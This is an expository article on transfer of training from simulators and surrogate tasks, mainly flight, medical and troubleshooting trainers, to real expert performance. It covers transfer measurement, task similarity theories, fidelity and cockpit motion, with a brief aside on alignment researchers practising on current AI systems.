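# Transfer from simulators and surrogate tasks to real expert performance

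## What it means for practice to transfer

Transfer of training is the effect that practising one task has on learning or performing another. It matters when the real task is too dangerous, expensive or rare to practise, or does not exist yet. Much of the experimental evidence comes from flight training. In the mid-1990s, students at the University of Illinois were learning to fly by instruments alone, and some of them practised first on a personal computer with flight controls, rudder pedals and a monitor that displayed six instruments. One exercise was the instrument landing system approach, in which the pilot follows radio beams down towards the runway. On average, these students needed 2.7 attempts to meet the required standard on the computer, then another 1.5 to meet it in a Beechcraft, a light single-engine aircraft.

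In *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices*, Taylor, Lintern and colleagues (1997) compared students who had first practiced at a computer with students taught only in the aircraft. The first group clearly improved at the computer and then needed 1.5 attempts to manage the approach in the aircraft, but they might have done as well without the practice. The aircraft-only group needed 2.25 attempts, so the transfer was three quarters of an attempt.

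### Positive, zero and negative transfer

The target task is the one people ultimately need to do well, such as flying a Beechcraft or operating on a patient. A practice task is what they practise instead. Some practice tasks use simulators, which are devices or staged settings that imitate the target task. Others are surrogate tasks, which differ from the target task and are usually simpler or faster. For example, a forecaster might practise on next month's events in the hope of judging the next decade better.

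Transfer is positive when earlier practice makes the target task easier to learn or improves performance on it, and negative when it makes the target task slower to learn or worsens performance on it. *Transfer*, a National Academies review chapter on training for performance, measures both against how people learn the target task without a prior task. Transfer is zero when earlier practice makes no difference by that comparison.

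Transfer in the Illinois lessons was positive in some cases, near zero in others, and appeared negative in a few. In the lessons that introduced steep turns, students with computer practice needed 0.95 hours in the aircraft and students without it needed 1.52. Over three later lessons, mostly review, the two groups needed 4.72 and 4.75 hours, so about three and a half hours of computer practice saved almost no time in the air. In another review lesson, the students with computer practice were slower, at 2.38 hours against 2.25, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. The largest apparent loss was 25 percent, on holding patterns (the loops a pilot flies while waiting for clearance), where students with computer practice needed 1.25 attempts against 1.00. That result came from an early set of only 27 students, and Taylor and colleagues gave no significance test for it. A negative result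 of this kind is not by itself evidence that practice did harm.

### Getting better at the practice task, and liking it

Trainees and instructors see improvement on the practice task every day, so they can easily mistake it for transfer. The National Academies describe an experiment in which the psychologists Logan and Klapp had people do arithmetic with letters, such as judging whether A + 2 = D, for 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems each. Each extra step along the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to the response time in the first session but only 45 in the twelfth. The lack of transfer became apparent only when Logan and Klapp switched to ten new letters and kept everything else the same. The time per step then rose almost to its original level. Logan's explanation is that people had memorized the answers to particular problems and had become only slightly better at counting through the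 alphabet.

Trainees' liking for the training is no better as a guide. Some flight simulators sit on a platform that tilts and shakes with the simulated aircraft. Zaal, Schroeder and Chung, in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, summed up earlier experiments on airliner tasks: pilots prefer to train with motion, yet the motion in a typical training simulator leaves most objective measures of their later performance unchanged. Where it did change a measure, the pilots who had trained without motion more often came out ahead. (Those experiments tested the pilots in simulators as well, a limitation discussed below.)

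Enthusiasm may still affect how well a practice task works. In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) compared two groups of beginners who had each spent 11 hours in the same model of ground trainer. In 1969, when the machines were new and the instructors liked them, the training saved 11.0 hours in the aircraft. By 1972, when the machines kept breaking down and the instructors had lost patience, it saved 7.2 hours. Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that lost enthusiasm partly caused the drop, though they also noted that the difference could easily be due to chance and that the two courses ran in different seasons. Even if they were right, a survey of how much people enjoyed the trainer would not have shown how many hours it saved.

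### Performance during practice and lasting learning

Another reason to distrust a good practice session is that performance and learning can move in opposite directions, as Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) explain in *Learning Versus Performance*. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, and it goes up and down for temporary reasons. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets someone use the skill later and in other settings.

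The clearest demonstrations come from changing the order of practice. In 1979, Shea and Morgan taught people three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over small wooden barriers in a set sequence. Everyone attempted each movement 18 times. One group finished all its attempts at one movement before starting the next, while the other practised the three in an unpredictable order. The first group was faster during practice, but the mixed group was faster overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later, and much faster when the movements were tested in random order. The mixed group also did better on a new movement that nobody had practised.

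A plausible explanation is that the orderly schedule leaves out part of the skill. Charney and Reder, whose work the National Academies reviewed, proposed that any skill includes recognising which procedure a situation calls for. A trainee who repeats one procedure 18 times never has to make that choice, so the session goes smoothly.

Varied practice has a similar effect. Kerr and Booth had one group of children practise tossing beanbags at a target from three feet, and another group from two and four feet. When both groups later threw from three feet, the second group was more accurate, even though it had never practised that distance. In another experiment, trainees looked for faults in a computer simulation of a chemical plant. Those who practised on highly varied problems made more errors during practice than those who practised on similar ones, but afterwards they solved more new problems.

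Poor performance during practice can also hide learning. People who practised climbing a ladder with little rest climbed fewer rungs in training than people who had plenty of rest, but caught up with them on a later test, once the fatigue had gone.

Learners rarely notice which kind of practice teaches them more. When the British postal service wanted its workers to learn to type postcodes, Baddeley and Longman found that workers who spread their practice over more days retained the skill better than those who crammed. But the workers on the better schedule were less satisfied with it because they felt they were falling behind, and they were in fact behind after the same number of days. In a later study, people learned to recognise painters' styles, either one painter at a time or with the painters mixed. Mixing worked better on a test with new paintings, but when asked after the test, an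 overwhelming majority still said that one painter at a time had taught them more.

Much of the evidence that Soderstrom and Bjork review concerns retention, meaning performance on the same task some days later. A skill has to last to transfer, but a lasting skill can still be the wrong one for the target task. The beanbag and chemical plant experiments come closer to measuring transfer, since they tested people on something they had not practised, but none of this evidence replaces measuring performance on the target task.

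### The experiment that measures transfer

The standard experiment follows from the definition. A researcher finds people who have yet to learn the target task and assigns them at random to two groups. One group works on the practice task, often until each person reaches a fixed standard, and the control group skips it. Both groups then learn the target task, and the researcher counts what each group needs, in attempts or hours, to reach the same standard there. If the control group needs *Y*c and the practice group needs *Y*x, then

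percent transfer = (*Y*c − *Y*x) / *Y*c × 100.

For the instrument landing approach this gives (2.25 − 1.50) / 2.25, or 33 percent. The formula doesn't account for the amount of practice. The Illinois students made 2.7 attempts at the desk to save 0.75 in the air, so they made more attempts in total than the control group. This is worthwhile only if desk time is much cheaper than flying time, so aviation researchers also calculate the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the saving divided by the amount of practice.

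The experiment needs careful scoring. Taylor and colleagues had instructors check one or two instruments at set moments and mark whether the student was, for example, within 100 feet of the assigned altitude, which left less to opinion than an overall grade would. The instructors were also the experimenters, so they could still have been biased. Three pilots who did not know which group a student belonged to ran the formal checks at the end of a stage. The study's positive results are in line with those of Ortiz (1994), in *Effectiveness of PC-Based Flight Simulation*, whose computer-trained students flew a small Cessna significantly better than a control group.

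How strong the evidence for transfer looks can depend on what is measured. Povenmire and Roscoe gave four groups of beginners 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer alongside their flying lessons. The students who passed the final flight check did so after an average of 45.4, 40.3, 38.6 and 37.9 hours in the aircraft, respectively. Differences that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0014). But the course schedule narrowed the spread between students, because nobody could finish the syllabus and take the check before about 25 hours, and slow learners tended to take it when the semester ended. So Povenmire and Roscoe also fitted a line through each student's scores on successive checks to estimate when the student had reached the passing standard. The group averages hardly changed, but the spread between students roughly doubled, and the differences were no longer statistically significant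 (p = 0.29).

Both sets of averages also leave out the 19 of 65 students who did not pass. If trainer practice had caused more of the weak students to fail, those who passed would have looked faster even if the practice had not helped them. That seems unlikely here, since 71 percent passed with trainer practice and 70 percent without.

Control groups sometimes practice too. *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature* (Neal, Fussell and Hampton, 2020) describes a design in which both groups train in a simulator and only one gets the feature under study, such as motion. This design can establish whether the feature helps, but not whether simulator practice is better than none.

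### Testing in a second simulator

Of the 26 aeroplane studies from 2004 to 2018 that Neal and colleagues reviewed, 10 tested people in a real aircraft and 16 used another simulator as a stand-in, a design known as quasi-transfer. Zaal and colleagues list several reasons for not testing in a real aircraft, including the expense, the number of pilots required, the disruption to training courses and the safety risk. They knew of no experiment that had measured transfer to a commercial airliner. In their own study, 61 pilots trained on four difficult airliner manoeuvres with different amounts of simulator motion. All of them then repeated the manoeuvres in a NASA simulator that moves about ten times as far as an ordinary training simulator.

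Zaal and colleagues argue that if such a test shows a relevant difference between the groups, it is reasonable to assume that the feature matters in the aircraft too. They add that a finding of no difference means little unless the study had enough pilots to detect one. The first claim seems too generous, because the test machine is still a simulator. If it and the training device both leave out the same part of real flight, trainees who have learned to do without it will perform no worse in the test but may perform much worse in the aircraft. Comparisons between the two designs have found only partial agreement.

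The design is weaker still when the second simulator is no better than the first. Somerville, Lynar and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Reality Flight Simulation*, trained university students to fly a simple square pattern in a virtual reality headset and tested them on a flat screen. They compared 60 students who took the test before the training with 46 others who took it afterwards, because course rules forbade teaching some students differently from the rest. The trained students flew much more accurately, by almost one standard deviation. But training and test used the same computer, software, joystick and pedals, so the students certainly got better at flying that program with that joystick. Somerville and colleagues conclude that such headsets are effective for teaching basic flight skills, which is a claim about flying aircraft, but they did not test any students in an aircraft.

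### When the target task does not exist yet

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. It requires technical skill and also judgment about which problems, methods and results will matter for systems well beyond any that can be studied now. Exercising that judgment is the target task, and researchers can't practise it directly because those systems don't exist yet. Instead, they work on current AI systems and on toy models, which are small, simplified systems built to study one phenomenon. They can get visibly better at working on both, but whether this makes them better judges of later systems is a question about transfer. No control-group experiment can answer it until those later systems exist. The closest substitute, which resembles the simulator-to-simulator design, is to train people's judgment on older AI systems and test it on newer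 ones, though both may lack whatever will matter most later.

Choosing a practice task, in aviation or in alignment, involves a series of decisions that build on one another. Designers first compare the practice task with the target task, which takes little effort and lets them predict transfer before anyone has built anything. The comparison helps them decide how realistic to make the practice and whether trainees should practise the whole task or its parts. A sensible design can still teach habits that fail in the target task, so designers have to look for those habits and then prepare trainees for surprises that no session has rehearsed. The next step is to measure how much real practice the substitute saves, which a licensing authority or an employer needs to know to decide how many practice hours to credit. The last step is to check real outcomes, such as whether patients do better when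 their surgeons have trained on a simulator.

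## Predicting transfer from the similarity of two tasks

Some similarities between a practice task and its target task help transfer, but others make no difference or do harm, even though most people would expect more transfer between more similar tasks. Psychologists have been arguing since 1901 about which similarities matter.

### Identical elements

In 1901, many educators thought of the mind as a muscle that Latin or geometry would strengthen for every other subject. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this belief that year in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, using tasks much more alike than Latin and business. Six people guessed the areas of paper shapes, with three squares of known size for comparison. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess. After as many as one or two thousand practice guesses, they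 guessed the areas of the original shapes again, without checking.

By the end of practice, the six people's average errors on the practice rectangles ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, which they judged without feedback, their average errors ranged from 5.2 to 21.0, and two people did worse than before they practised. The lack of feedback explains part of this gap, because their errors also rose, to between about 3 and 15, when they judged familiar rectangles without it. But five of the six improved more on the rectangles than on the other shapes.

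The exception, subject "Be.", cut the average error on the other shapes from 28.0 to 5.2. Thorndike and Woodworth explained that Be. had discovered a constant error in the practice guesses and learned to allow for it, which helped as much with a circle as with a rectangle.

In another experiment, Thorndike and Woodworth had five people practise marking every word containing both *e* and *s* on a page, and tested them on other pairs of letters. Accuracy improved most for the pairs that shared a letter with the practised pair, *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*. Practice on one task could also worsen performance on another. After one person spent about 250 minutes marking verbs, errors on that task fell from 22 to 11, but errors in marking other parts of speech rose from 15 to 50. The experiments were small and the test pages varied in difficulty, so Thorndike and Woodworth warned readers not to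 take individual records too seriously.

They concluded that practice on one task probably improves performance on another only where the two share identical elements, but they never defined precisely what an element was. Their examples include a mental picture of a rectangle of 49 square centimetres, a habit of correcting one's guesses and a way of moving the eyes along a line of print. The National Academies point out that a researcher who observes transfer and then works out which elements must have been identical is arguing in a circle.

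It is also hard to guess the elements in advance. Logan and Klapp's letter arithmetic still looked like the same task after the letters changed, yet almost nothing transferred. MacKay found the reverse in 1982. He had people who spoke English and German say one sentence 12 times, as fast as they could, and they got down to about two seconds. When they switched to the same sentence in the other language, they were just as fast, even though their mouth movements were completely different. MacKay's explanation was that they could already pronounce both languages fluently, so only the sentence's meaning was new to them, and the two versions shared it. A useful comparison of two tasks therefore has to include what the trainee already knows.

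### Osgood's transfer surface

In 1949 the psychologist Charles Osgood split similarity into two parts, the similarity of the cues and the similarity of the responses to them. He plotted predicted transfer as a curved surface over a flat base, with positive transfer above the base and negative transfer below it. One side of the base runs from identical cues to unrelated ones. The other runs from identical responses through similar and unrelated ones to directly opposed ones.

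Transfer is highest when both cues and responses are identical, since that is more practice at the same task. If the responses stay identical and the cues become less alike, transfer falls gradually to zero. If the cues stay identical and the responses change, transfer falls much faster. It passes through zero while the responses are still quite similar, is clearly negative once they are unrelated, and is lowest when they are opposed. When the cues are unrelated, transfer is zero whatever the responses are.

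A pilot might train in a cockpit where pushing a lever forward lowers the flaps, the panels on the wings that help an aircraft fly slowly for landing. In the real aircraft, whose cockpit looks similar, the pilot has to pull an identical lever back. Because the same cue now requires the opposite response, this lever is at the lowest point on the surface. The familiar lever prompts the practised push, which raises the flaps. If the real lever looked quite different and sat somewhere else, the prediction would move towards zero. Making the training cockpit look more like the real one would therefore make this problem worse, unless the designers also corrected the direction of the lever.

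Osgood built the surface from verbal learning experiments, mostly with word lists. People learned to answer one word, syllable or shape with another, and then learned a second list in which the cues, the answers or both had changed. In one of Osgood's own experiments, they first learned to answer the letters "c.m." with "elated", and later with "high", "left" or "low". All the new answers interfered with the old one, but those with a similar meaning interfered less.

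Later tests supported only part of Osgood's surface, according to a review in Knight's *Meaningfulness and Degree of First-List Learning as Related to Transfer* (1974). In 1956 Bugelski and Cadwallader tested 16 combinations of cue and response similarity. Osgood's predictions were close to their results when only the cue varied, but poor when only the response varied, especially for similar and opposed responses. Wimer found much the same problem in 1964, although a 1962 test by Dallett broadly agreed with Osgood.

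The flap lever falls in the least certain part of the surface, since Osgood described his points for opposed responses as hypothetical. Opposite words may also be a poor model of opposite movements, because someone who has learned to answer "high" can reach "low" by thinking of the opposite. In one experiment that Knight reviewed, people did significantly better when the new answers were opposites or synonyms of the old ones. The same strategy could help a pilot who has time to think, but not one whose hand is already moving. The prediction of harm still seems right for the lever, but the word lists are weak evidence for it.

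Osgood's two axes also leave out how cues and responses are paired. Suppose the flap lever and the landing gear lever have changed places between the two cockpits. Both cockpits have the same cues and responses, so a designer who compared cues and responses separately would predict excellent transfer. Knight reports that re-pairing the words in a list usually causes massive negative transfer. Designers therefore have to compare each cue together with its response.

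The amount of practice can also affect whether transfer is positive or negative. Osgood predicted no transfer when people learn to give old responses to new cues. Experimenters have found positive transfer when the responses were hard to learn or practice was brief, because people already knew the responses. They have found negative transfer after long practice with easy material, because each response had become firmly tied to its old cue. To account for this, Martin proposed three surfaces in 1965: one for learning the responses, one for the link from cue to response and one for the link from response back to cue. The net transfer depends on how strong each of these has become.

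Zero on Osgood's surface usually represents the performance of a control group that first learned an unrelated list. Researchers use this control because people get better at learning lists in general. In one experiment, people who learned one list every two days were still improving after many lists. As in the simulator studies where both groups practise, a group that does worse than this control might still do better than people with no practice.

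### Shared if-then rules

Singley and Anderson found a way to specify the elements in advance. They described a skill as a set of production rules, each linking a condition to an action. In text editing, one rule might be to type the delete-word command if you want to delete a word and the cursor is at its start. According to the National Academies, Singley and Anderson wrote 107 such rules, enough to simulate editing in three computer programs. Some rules applied to all three programs, some to two, and the rest to only one. Singley and Anderson then taught people the programs in different orders. They expected people to save more time on a second program the more of its rules they had already learned, and the results strongly supported this.

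*Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports a similar success with two screen editors that differed only in whether the user gave the command before or after picking the text. A model made of production rules correctly predicted how long people would take to learn the editors.

A count of shared rules can still mislead, because two cockpits might share 99 rules out of 100 and differ only in the reversed flap lever. Anderson's wider theory allows for such a conflict. When two rules fit the same situation, the pilot tends to apply the more specific or more practised one, and so would keep pushing the lever until they had practised pulling it enough. But a designer will only find such a conflict by looking for rules with the same "if" and a different "then".

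### Practising the same kind of thinking

Two tasks can share their subject matter and still require different thinking. In 1977 Morris, Bransford and Franks showed people a series of words. For some words, people judged meaning, such as whether the word fitted a sentence, and for others they judged whether the word rhymed with another. On an ordinary memory test, people remembered more of the words they had judged for meaning. But when they had to pick out words that rhymed with the earlier ones, they did better on the words they had judged for rhyme. Morris and colleagues used the term transfer-appropriate processing for the idea that practice helps to the extent that it exercises the mental operations the later task requires.

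The National Academies describe a similar result from aviation, where people trained to recognise correct flight paths became better at recognising them but not at producing them. Programming students who practised working out what code does improved at that but not at writing code, and the reverse was also true. A trainee who watches recordings of good landings and marks the errors may therefore become better at judging landings without becoming better at landing.

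### The information that guides action

Production rules are little help in predicting transfer when the hard part of a task is learning to see the cue. A student pilot can memorise "if you are too high, descend faster" in a minute, but may need many flights to learn to tell from the view ahead that the aircraft is too high.

Gavan Lintern, who also worked on the Illinois experiments, proposed in 1991 that skills transfer because people have become more sensitive to the information that guides their actions. *An ecological theory of learning transfer in human activity* (2024) explains his view with the approach to a runway. The pilot looks at the horizon and at the point on the runway where the aircraft should come down. On a straight path to that point, the angle between the two lines of sight stays the same all the way. If the aircraft is at height *h* and horizontal distance *d*, the angle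 θ is given by

tan θ = *h* / *d*,

and on the correct path *h* and *d* shrink in proportion. A pilot on a three-degree path sees the aim point three degrees below the horizon, whether the runway is five kilometres away or one. If the angle grows, the aircraft is too high. On Lintern's account, a practice task for landing has to preserve this angle and teach the student to notice small changes in it. The colour of the aircraft makes no difference.

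The same idea applies to decisions. Suppose that in a chess game Black has only a king, and White has a king and a pawn about to run to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen. Black can catch the pawn if the black king can step into an imaginary square whose sides are as long as the pawn's remaining path. Two positions can look almost the same but have different answers, or look quite different but have the same answer. A player who practises seeing the square should be able to use it anywhere on the board.

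*An ecological theory of learning transfer* also qualifies Lintern's account, because people who can use information in one activity can't always use it in another. Babies who refuse to reach across a risky gap while sitting, a posture they know well, will reach across the same gap when they have only recently begun to crawl. Designers therefore need to preserve the link between information and action, an idea that sports researchers have developed as representative design. They also face a version of Thorndike's problem, because they have to work out which information matters. They can do this from geometry for a runway approach, but in most tasks the information is harder to identify.

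### Comparing two tasks before building anything

Designers can use these ideas to compare two tasks. It is best to describe the target task first, because a designer who starts with the practice task can easily overlook what it lacks. For each action in the target task, the designer writes down the cue that should prompt it, the decision the person has to make, and the response. The designer then describes the practice task in the same way and compares the two descriptions. It also helps to note what trainees can already do, since they have little to gain from practising it.

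Here is part of such a comparison for an imaginary landing trainer.

| Part of the task | In the trainer | In the aircraft | Predicted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the descent | Angle below the horizon, on a screen | Same angle, through the window | Positive |
| Lowering the flaps | Push the lever | Pull an identical lever | Negative |
| Deciding to abandon the landing | Instructor gives the order | Pilot has to spot the danger | None for the decision |
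| Reading the airspeed | Familiar dial | Same dial | Little, if trainees already read it fluently |

A match in cue, decision and response predicts positive transfer if trainees still have something to learn. Trainees get no practice at any cue or decision that the trainer leaves out, however realistic the rest is. When the same cue calls for a different response, there is a risk of negative transfer, and opposed or swapped responses deserve the most attention. Responses can also match in direction but differ in size or effect. Investigators raised this concern about simulator training after American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in 2001. The table can omit differences that guide no action, such as seat colour.

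The comparison indicates whether transfer will be positive or negative for each part of the task, but not how much there will be overall. Such a table could not have predicted how many attempts in the aircraft the Illinois students would save. It also doesn't show how to weigh one dangerous conflict against a dozen useful matches, or how quickly trainees will unlearn the wrong response.

The table's accuracy also depends on how well the designer knows the target task. Asking experts is not enough, because they often can't describe the cues they use. Some flight instructors, for example, can't explain how they judge the descent path. A designer can learn more by hiding or altering a suspected cue and seeing whether the experts' performance gets worse. Even then, an important cue that nobody has thought of will be missing from both columns, and the two tasks will look more alike than they are.

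## Choosing how realistic a simulator should be

In *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices*, Stewart, Johnson and Howse (2008) argued that the way instructors use a simulator matters more than how closely it copies the aircraft. They were responding to US Army planners, who had asked the Army's behavioural research institute in 2006 and 2007 how realistic a new generation of helicopter simulators had to be. People who buy simulators, however, usually want them to be as lifelike as possible.

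One example is a trainer from around 1980 for refuelling a B-52 bomber in flight. It had a detailed cockpit, a sharp picture and a moving platform, yet a fixed course of five or seven sessions in it produced almost no transfer. The researcher Robert Nullmeyer then had each pilot continue until they could hold contact with the tanker for three minutes without an error. Copilots training as commanders now needed 40 percent fewer flights to become proficient, although the trainer was no more realistic than before. Some of them probably practised for longer under the new rule, which may explain part of the gain.

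### Physical and cognitive fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely a practice task looks, sounds, feels and moves like the target task. Cognitive fidelity is how closely the perceptions, judgments and decisions required by the practice task match those required by the target task. A simulator can be high in one and low in the other.

In a fault-finding trainer that William Rouse described in 1981, the screen showed a network of ten-sided shapes joined by arrows. Trainees saw that an output was wrong and checked one connection at a time until they found the broken part. The shapes looked nothing like an engine, but working back from a symptom to its cause is much of what a mechanic does. (Space Fortress, a video game that flight cadets have practised on, is a better-known case.)

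The opposite happened in the large NASA simulator that Zaal and colleagues used. In one exercise, a sudden upward gust always came at the same point in the approach to landing, so some pilots started to fly low just before it. The gust felt about as real as a ground-based simulator can make it, but these pilots no longer had to notice it and decide what to do.

Researchers also use the terms functional fidelity and psychological fidelity. Functional fidelity usually means how closely a device responds to the user's actions as the real equipment would. Psychological fidelity can mean the same as cognitive fidelity, or it can include stress and the feeling of being in the real situation. Roberts, Stanton and colleagues (2020) found in *You Say It Is Physical, I Say It Is Functional* that people use many of these terms interchangeably and often leave them undefined. Two experiments on "high-fidelity"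 training may therefore have little in common.

### Medical and troubleshooting trainers

Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 medical studies that compared a high-fidelity simulator with a low-fidelity one. The students were learning to listen to hearts and lungs, perform surgical techniques, or manage emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. Those who trained on either kind of simulator consistently did better than those with no training. High-fidelity simulators can cost close to six figures, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for them, and the average differences were only 1 to 2 percent.

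Doozandeh and Hedayati (2022), in *The Effect of Simulation Fidelity on Transfer of Training for Troubleshooting Professionals*, viewed realism more favourably. They gathered 57 experiments with 1,481 people who were learning to find faults in equipment such as radar sets, diesel engines and chemical plants. They rated each trainer's surface realism, which is close to physical fidelity, as low for abstract diagrams, medium for two-dimensional pictures of the parts, and high for video, three-dimensional graphics or real circuit boards. They also rated the transfer in each experiment as low, medium or high.

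They write in their abstract that medium-fidelity trainers had the highest overall transfer, but in their table of results, transfer was high most often with high-fidelity trainers. It was high in 17 of the 22 experiments with high-fidelity trainers, 13 of the 27 with medium-fidelity trainers and 2 of the 8 with low-fidelity trainers. Medium-fidelity trainers may still be the better purchase because they cost less.

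Doozandeh and Hedayati also report that more realism helped only trainees who were already highly skilled. That finding comes from eight experiments, all with mechanical systems. The three with high-fidelity trainers produced high transfer, and the other five produced medium transfer. The pattern among beginners was similar but weaker, with high transfer in 10 of 14 high-fidelity experiments, 7 of 14 medium-fidelity experiments and 1 of 4 low-fidelity experiments. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, so the data show neither that realism helped beginners nor that it failed to.

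These results may overstate the benefit of realism. In at least two of the studies, the final test used a simulator that one group had trained on, which gave that group an advantage. Only ten studies reported enough data to calculate an effect size. In those, the advantage of high-fidelity over medium-fidelity trainers was about 1.5 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.39 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished, with a margin of error that included zero.

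Both reviews can be right, because a low-fidelity trainer may keep far more of the task in one field than in the other. A medical student can hear the same heart murmur in a cheap recording as in an expensive mannequin. But a trainee looking at abstract shapes and arrows can't learn what a failing part looks like or which way the current flows. If so, more realism helps as long as it adds cues that the trainee will later act on, and helps little after that. But this explanation is after the fact, and the two reviews also differ in their tasks, tests and scoring of transfer.

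Such confusion led Hamstra and colleagues to propose in 2014 that medical educators stop using the word "fidelity" and speak separately of a simulator's physical resemblance and of how well its functions match the task. Grierson, who co-wrote the medical review, agreed that educators misuse the word but wanted to keep it, because whether a simulation prepares anyone still depends on how faithful it is to the real task. In Grierson's view, educators should judge that faithfulness by the information processing behind the skill. Under either proposal, a designer still has to compare the simulator's cues, decisions and responses with those of the real task, so the choice of word matters less than stating which of these the simulator reproduces.

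### The case of cockpit motion

Motion is one of the few realistic features that researchers can switch off without changing anything else in the simulator. The usual motion platform stands on six extending legs and can't keep accelerating in one direction as a real aircraft can. *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*, a review by Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman (2011), cites an airline association's estimate that full motion adds 25 percent to a simulator's rent.

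Simulator motion should help because the balance organs of the inner ear register a sudden push wherever the pilot is looking, while seeing its effect requires looking at the horizon or the instruments. Motion should therefore matter most for disturbances, such as a gust or a failing engine, and least when pilots begin a turn themselves and are already watching for the result.

Researchers at the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, tested this idea in four experiments for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They chose manoeuvres with disturbances to give motion the best chance of making a difference. Some pilots trained with the platform's motion and others without it, and all of them then took a test in the moving simulator.

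Bürki-Cohen and Go (2005), in *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*, describe the third experiment, with 49 newly hired airline pilots. Training managers matched the pilots by experience and then split them between training with motion and training without it. Each pilot practised three take-offs in which an engine failed when the aircraft was already going too fast to stop, and three landings on one engine in shifting winds. During training, the pilots with motion pressed the rudder pedal 0.47 seconds sooner after the engine failed, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the test, the pilots who had trained without motion reacted just as quickly as the others. They could use the jolt the first time they felt it, perhaps because people rely on their sense of balance all day and don't need to learn it in a simulator.

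The pilots who had trained with motion did keep one advantage, staying closer to the correct airspeed after the engine failure by 1.34 knots on average, in both training and the test. Because of technical problems, complete simulator data existed for only 29 of the 49 pilots, so the experiment could have missed other small effects.

The first two experiments used pilots who already flew the aircraft. In the first, with 42 crews, training with motion made almost no useful difference, but the platform barely reproduced the sideways push of a failing engine. NASA engineers helped improve the motion for the second, which used 40 Boeing 747 pilots. In the test, which included motion, the pilots who had trained without it followed the radio beam to the runway more closely than those who had trained with it, even though they had not felt motion since their training began. Zaal and colleagues suggest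 that these pilots had learned to make better use of what they could see.

The fourth experiment tested whether something cheaper could replace the platform. In *Transfer of Training from a Full-Flight Simulator*, Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go compared 20 inexperienced pilots who trained in a full flight simulator with 20 who trained in a fixed cockpit, where the seats moved up and down by less than an inch and loudspeakers shook the floor. During training, the pilots in the fixed cockpit landed harder, by 144 feet per minute, and worked the controls differently. In the test, usually a day later in the full simulator, Sparko and colleagues found no significant differences in how precisely the two groups flew, but they couldn't rule out a moderate difference. For example, after one type of engine failure, the gap in how steadily the groups held their heading could have been as large as 2.7 degrees.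 All the pilots later qualified on the real aircraft, but both groups had first done more sessions in the full simulator.

The US pilots' union objected in 2007 that pilots who train without motion adapt to its absence and may then fly differently than they would in a real aircraft. The Volpe pilots switched to motion without trouble, but this only partly answers the objection, because the motion platform can't produce the long, steady forces of flight either.

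Zaal and colleagues came closer to reproducing those forces by testing everyone in the far larger NASA simulator, and their results were mixed. When recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, the typical pilot who had trained with little or no motion set off another stall warning, while the typical pilot trained with more motion did not. (Whether the simulated aircraft behaves correctly in a stall is a separate problem.) After an engine failure, however, pilots who had trained without motion reacted faster (1.58 seconds) than those who had trained with the most motion (2.05 seconds). These pilots had never flown an airliner, and many hadn't mastered the manoeuvres by the time of the test, so the results may not apply to airline crews.

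De Winter, Dodou and Mulder (2012) combined 24 experiments on motion, some dating back to the 1960s. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, who saw the analysis before it was published, report the effects below. A value of 1 means training with motion improved later performance by one standard deviation.

| Experiments | Average effect of training with motion |
|---|---|
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 (not significant) |
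| Final test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |
| Aeroplane manoeuvres that the pilot begins | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Aeroplane disturbances | 0.84 |
| Helicopter flying | 0.86 |
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |

The contrast between the top two rows is the most important result. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues use it to defend their own experiments, which also tested pilots in a simulator. Such tests tend to show large benefits from motion, and theirs showed hardly any, so they argue that their tests can't have been biased against motion. That defence is fair, but the contrast also means that a benefit in a simulator is poor evidence of a benefit in the air. Pilots who trained with motion had already practised in the simulator under the test conditions, and the others had not.

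The large effects for disturbances and helicopters have the same problem. Each row divides the same 24 experiments differently, so those effects may come mostly from tests in simulators. Stewart and colleagues, who reviewed the question for Army helicopters, knew of no evidence that the benefits of motion carried over to the aircraft. The case for platform motion in airliner simulators is weak, though nobody has tested it in a real airliner. The question remains open for helicopters, which are less stable.

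### Does the best level of realism rise with skill?

In 1988 Alessi, a researcher on computer-based teaching, proposed that the best level of realism depends on the learner's experience. A beginner in a full cockpit faces dozens of dials, sounds and warnings without knowing which ones matter. Past a certain point, more realism makes the task harder to learn, and a pilot can't transfer a skill they never learned. Experts already know where to look, so they can handle the detail, and they have little left to learn from a simplified device. On this hypothesis, a simulator should become more realistic as the trainee improves.

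The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Stewart and colleagues noted in 2008 that it had attracted much theory and little research. The eight troubleshooting experiments with skilled trainees fit Alessi's prediction for experts. The results for beginners in the same review fit his prediction less well, because they did no worse with high-fidelity trainers. Doozandeh and Hedayati suggest that the fan, pump and television monitor on one realistic trainer could have distracted people, but they graded transfer as high for beginners who used that trainer and low for beginners who used its simplest alternative.

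The motion experiments are even evidence against the hypothesis, because experienced pilots gained nothing from motion on average. Experts may need realism only in the parts of a task that still challenge them. An airline captain who has felt hundreds of real take-offs has little to learn from feeling a simulated one, but may still have trouble working out which of several alarms to trust.

### Virtual reality

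Virtual-reality headsets make the choice more pressing because they offer a convincing view at a low price but usually leave out motion and the feel of real controls. *Beyond Full Flight Simulators* (2025) examines adding small motion platforms to helicopter trainers, because missing motion may make pilots uncomfortable and weaken their early training. The large helicopter effect in the meta-analysis partly supports this concern, though the reservation about simulator tests still applies.

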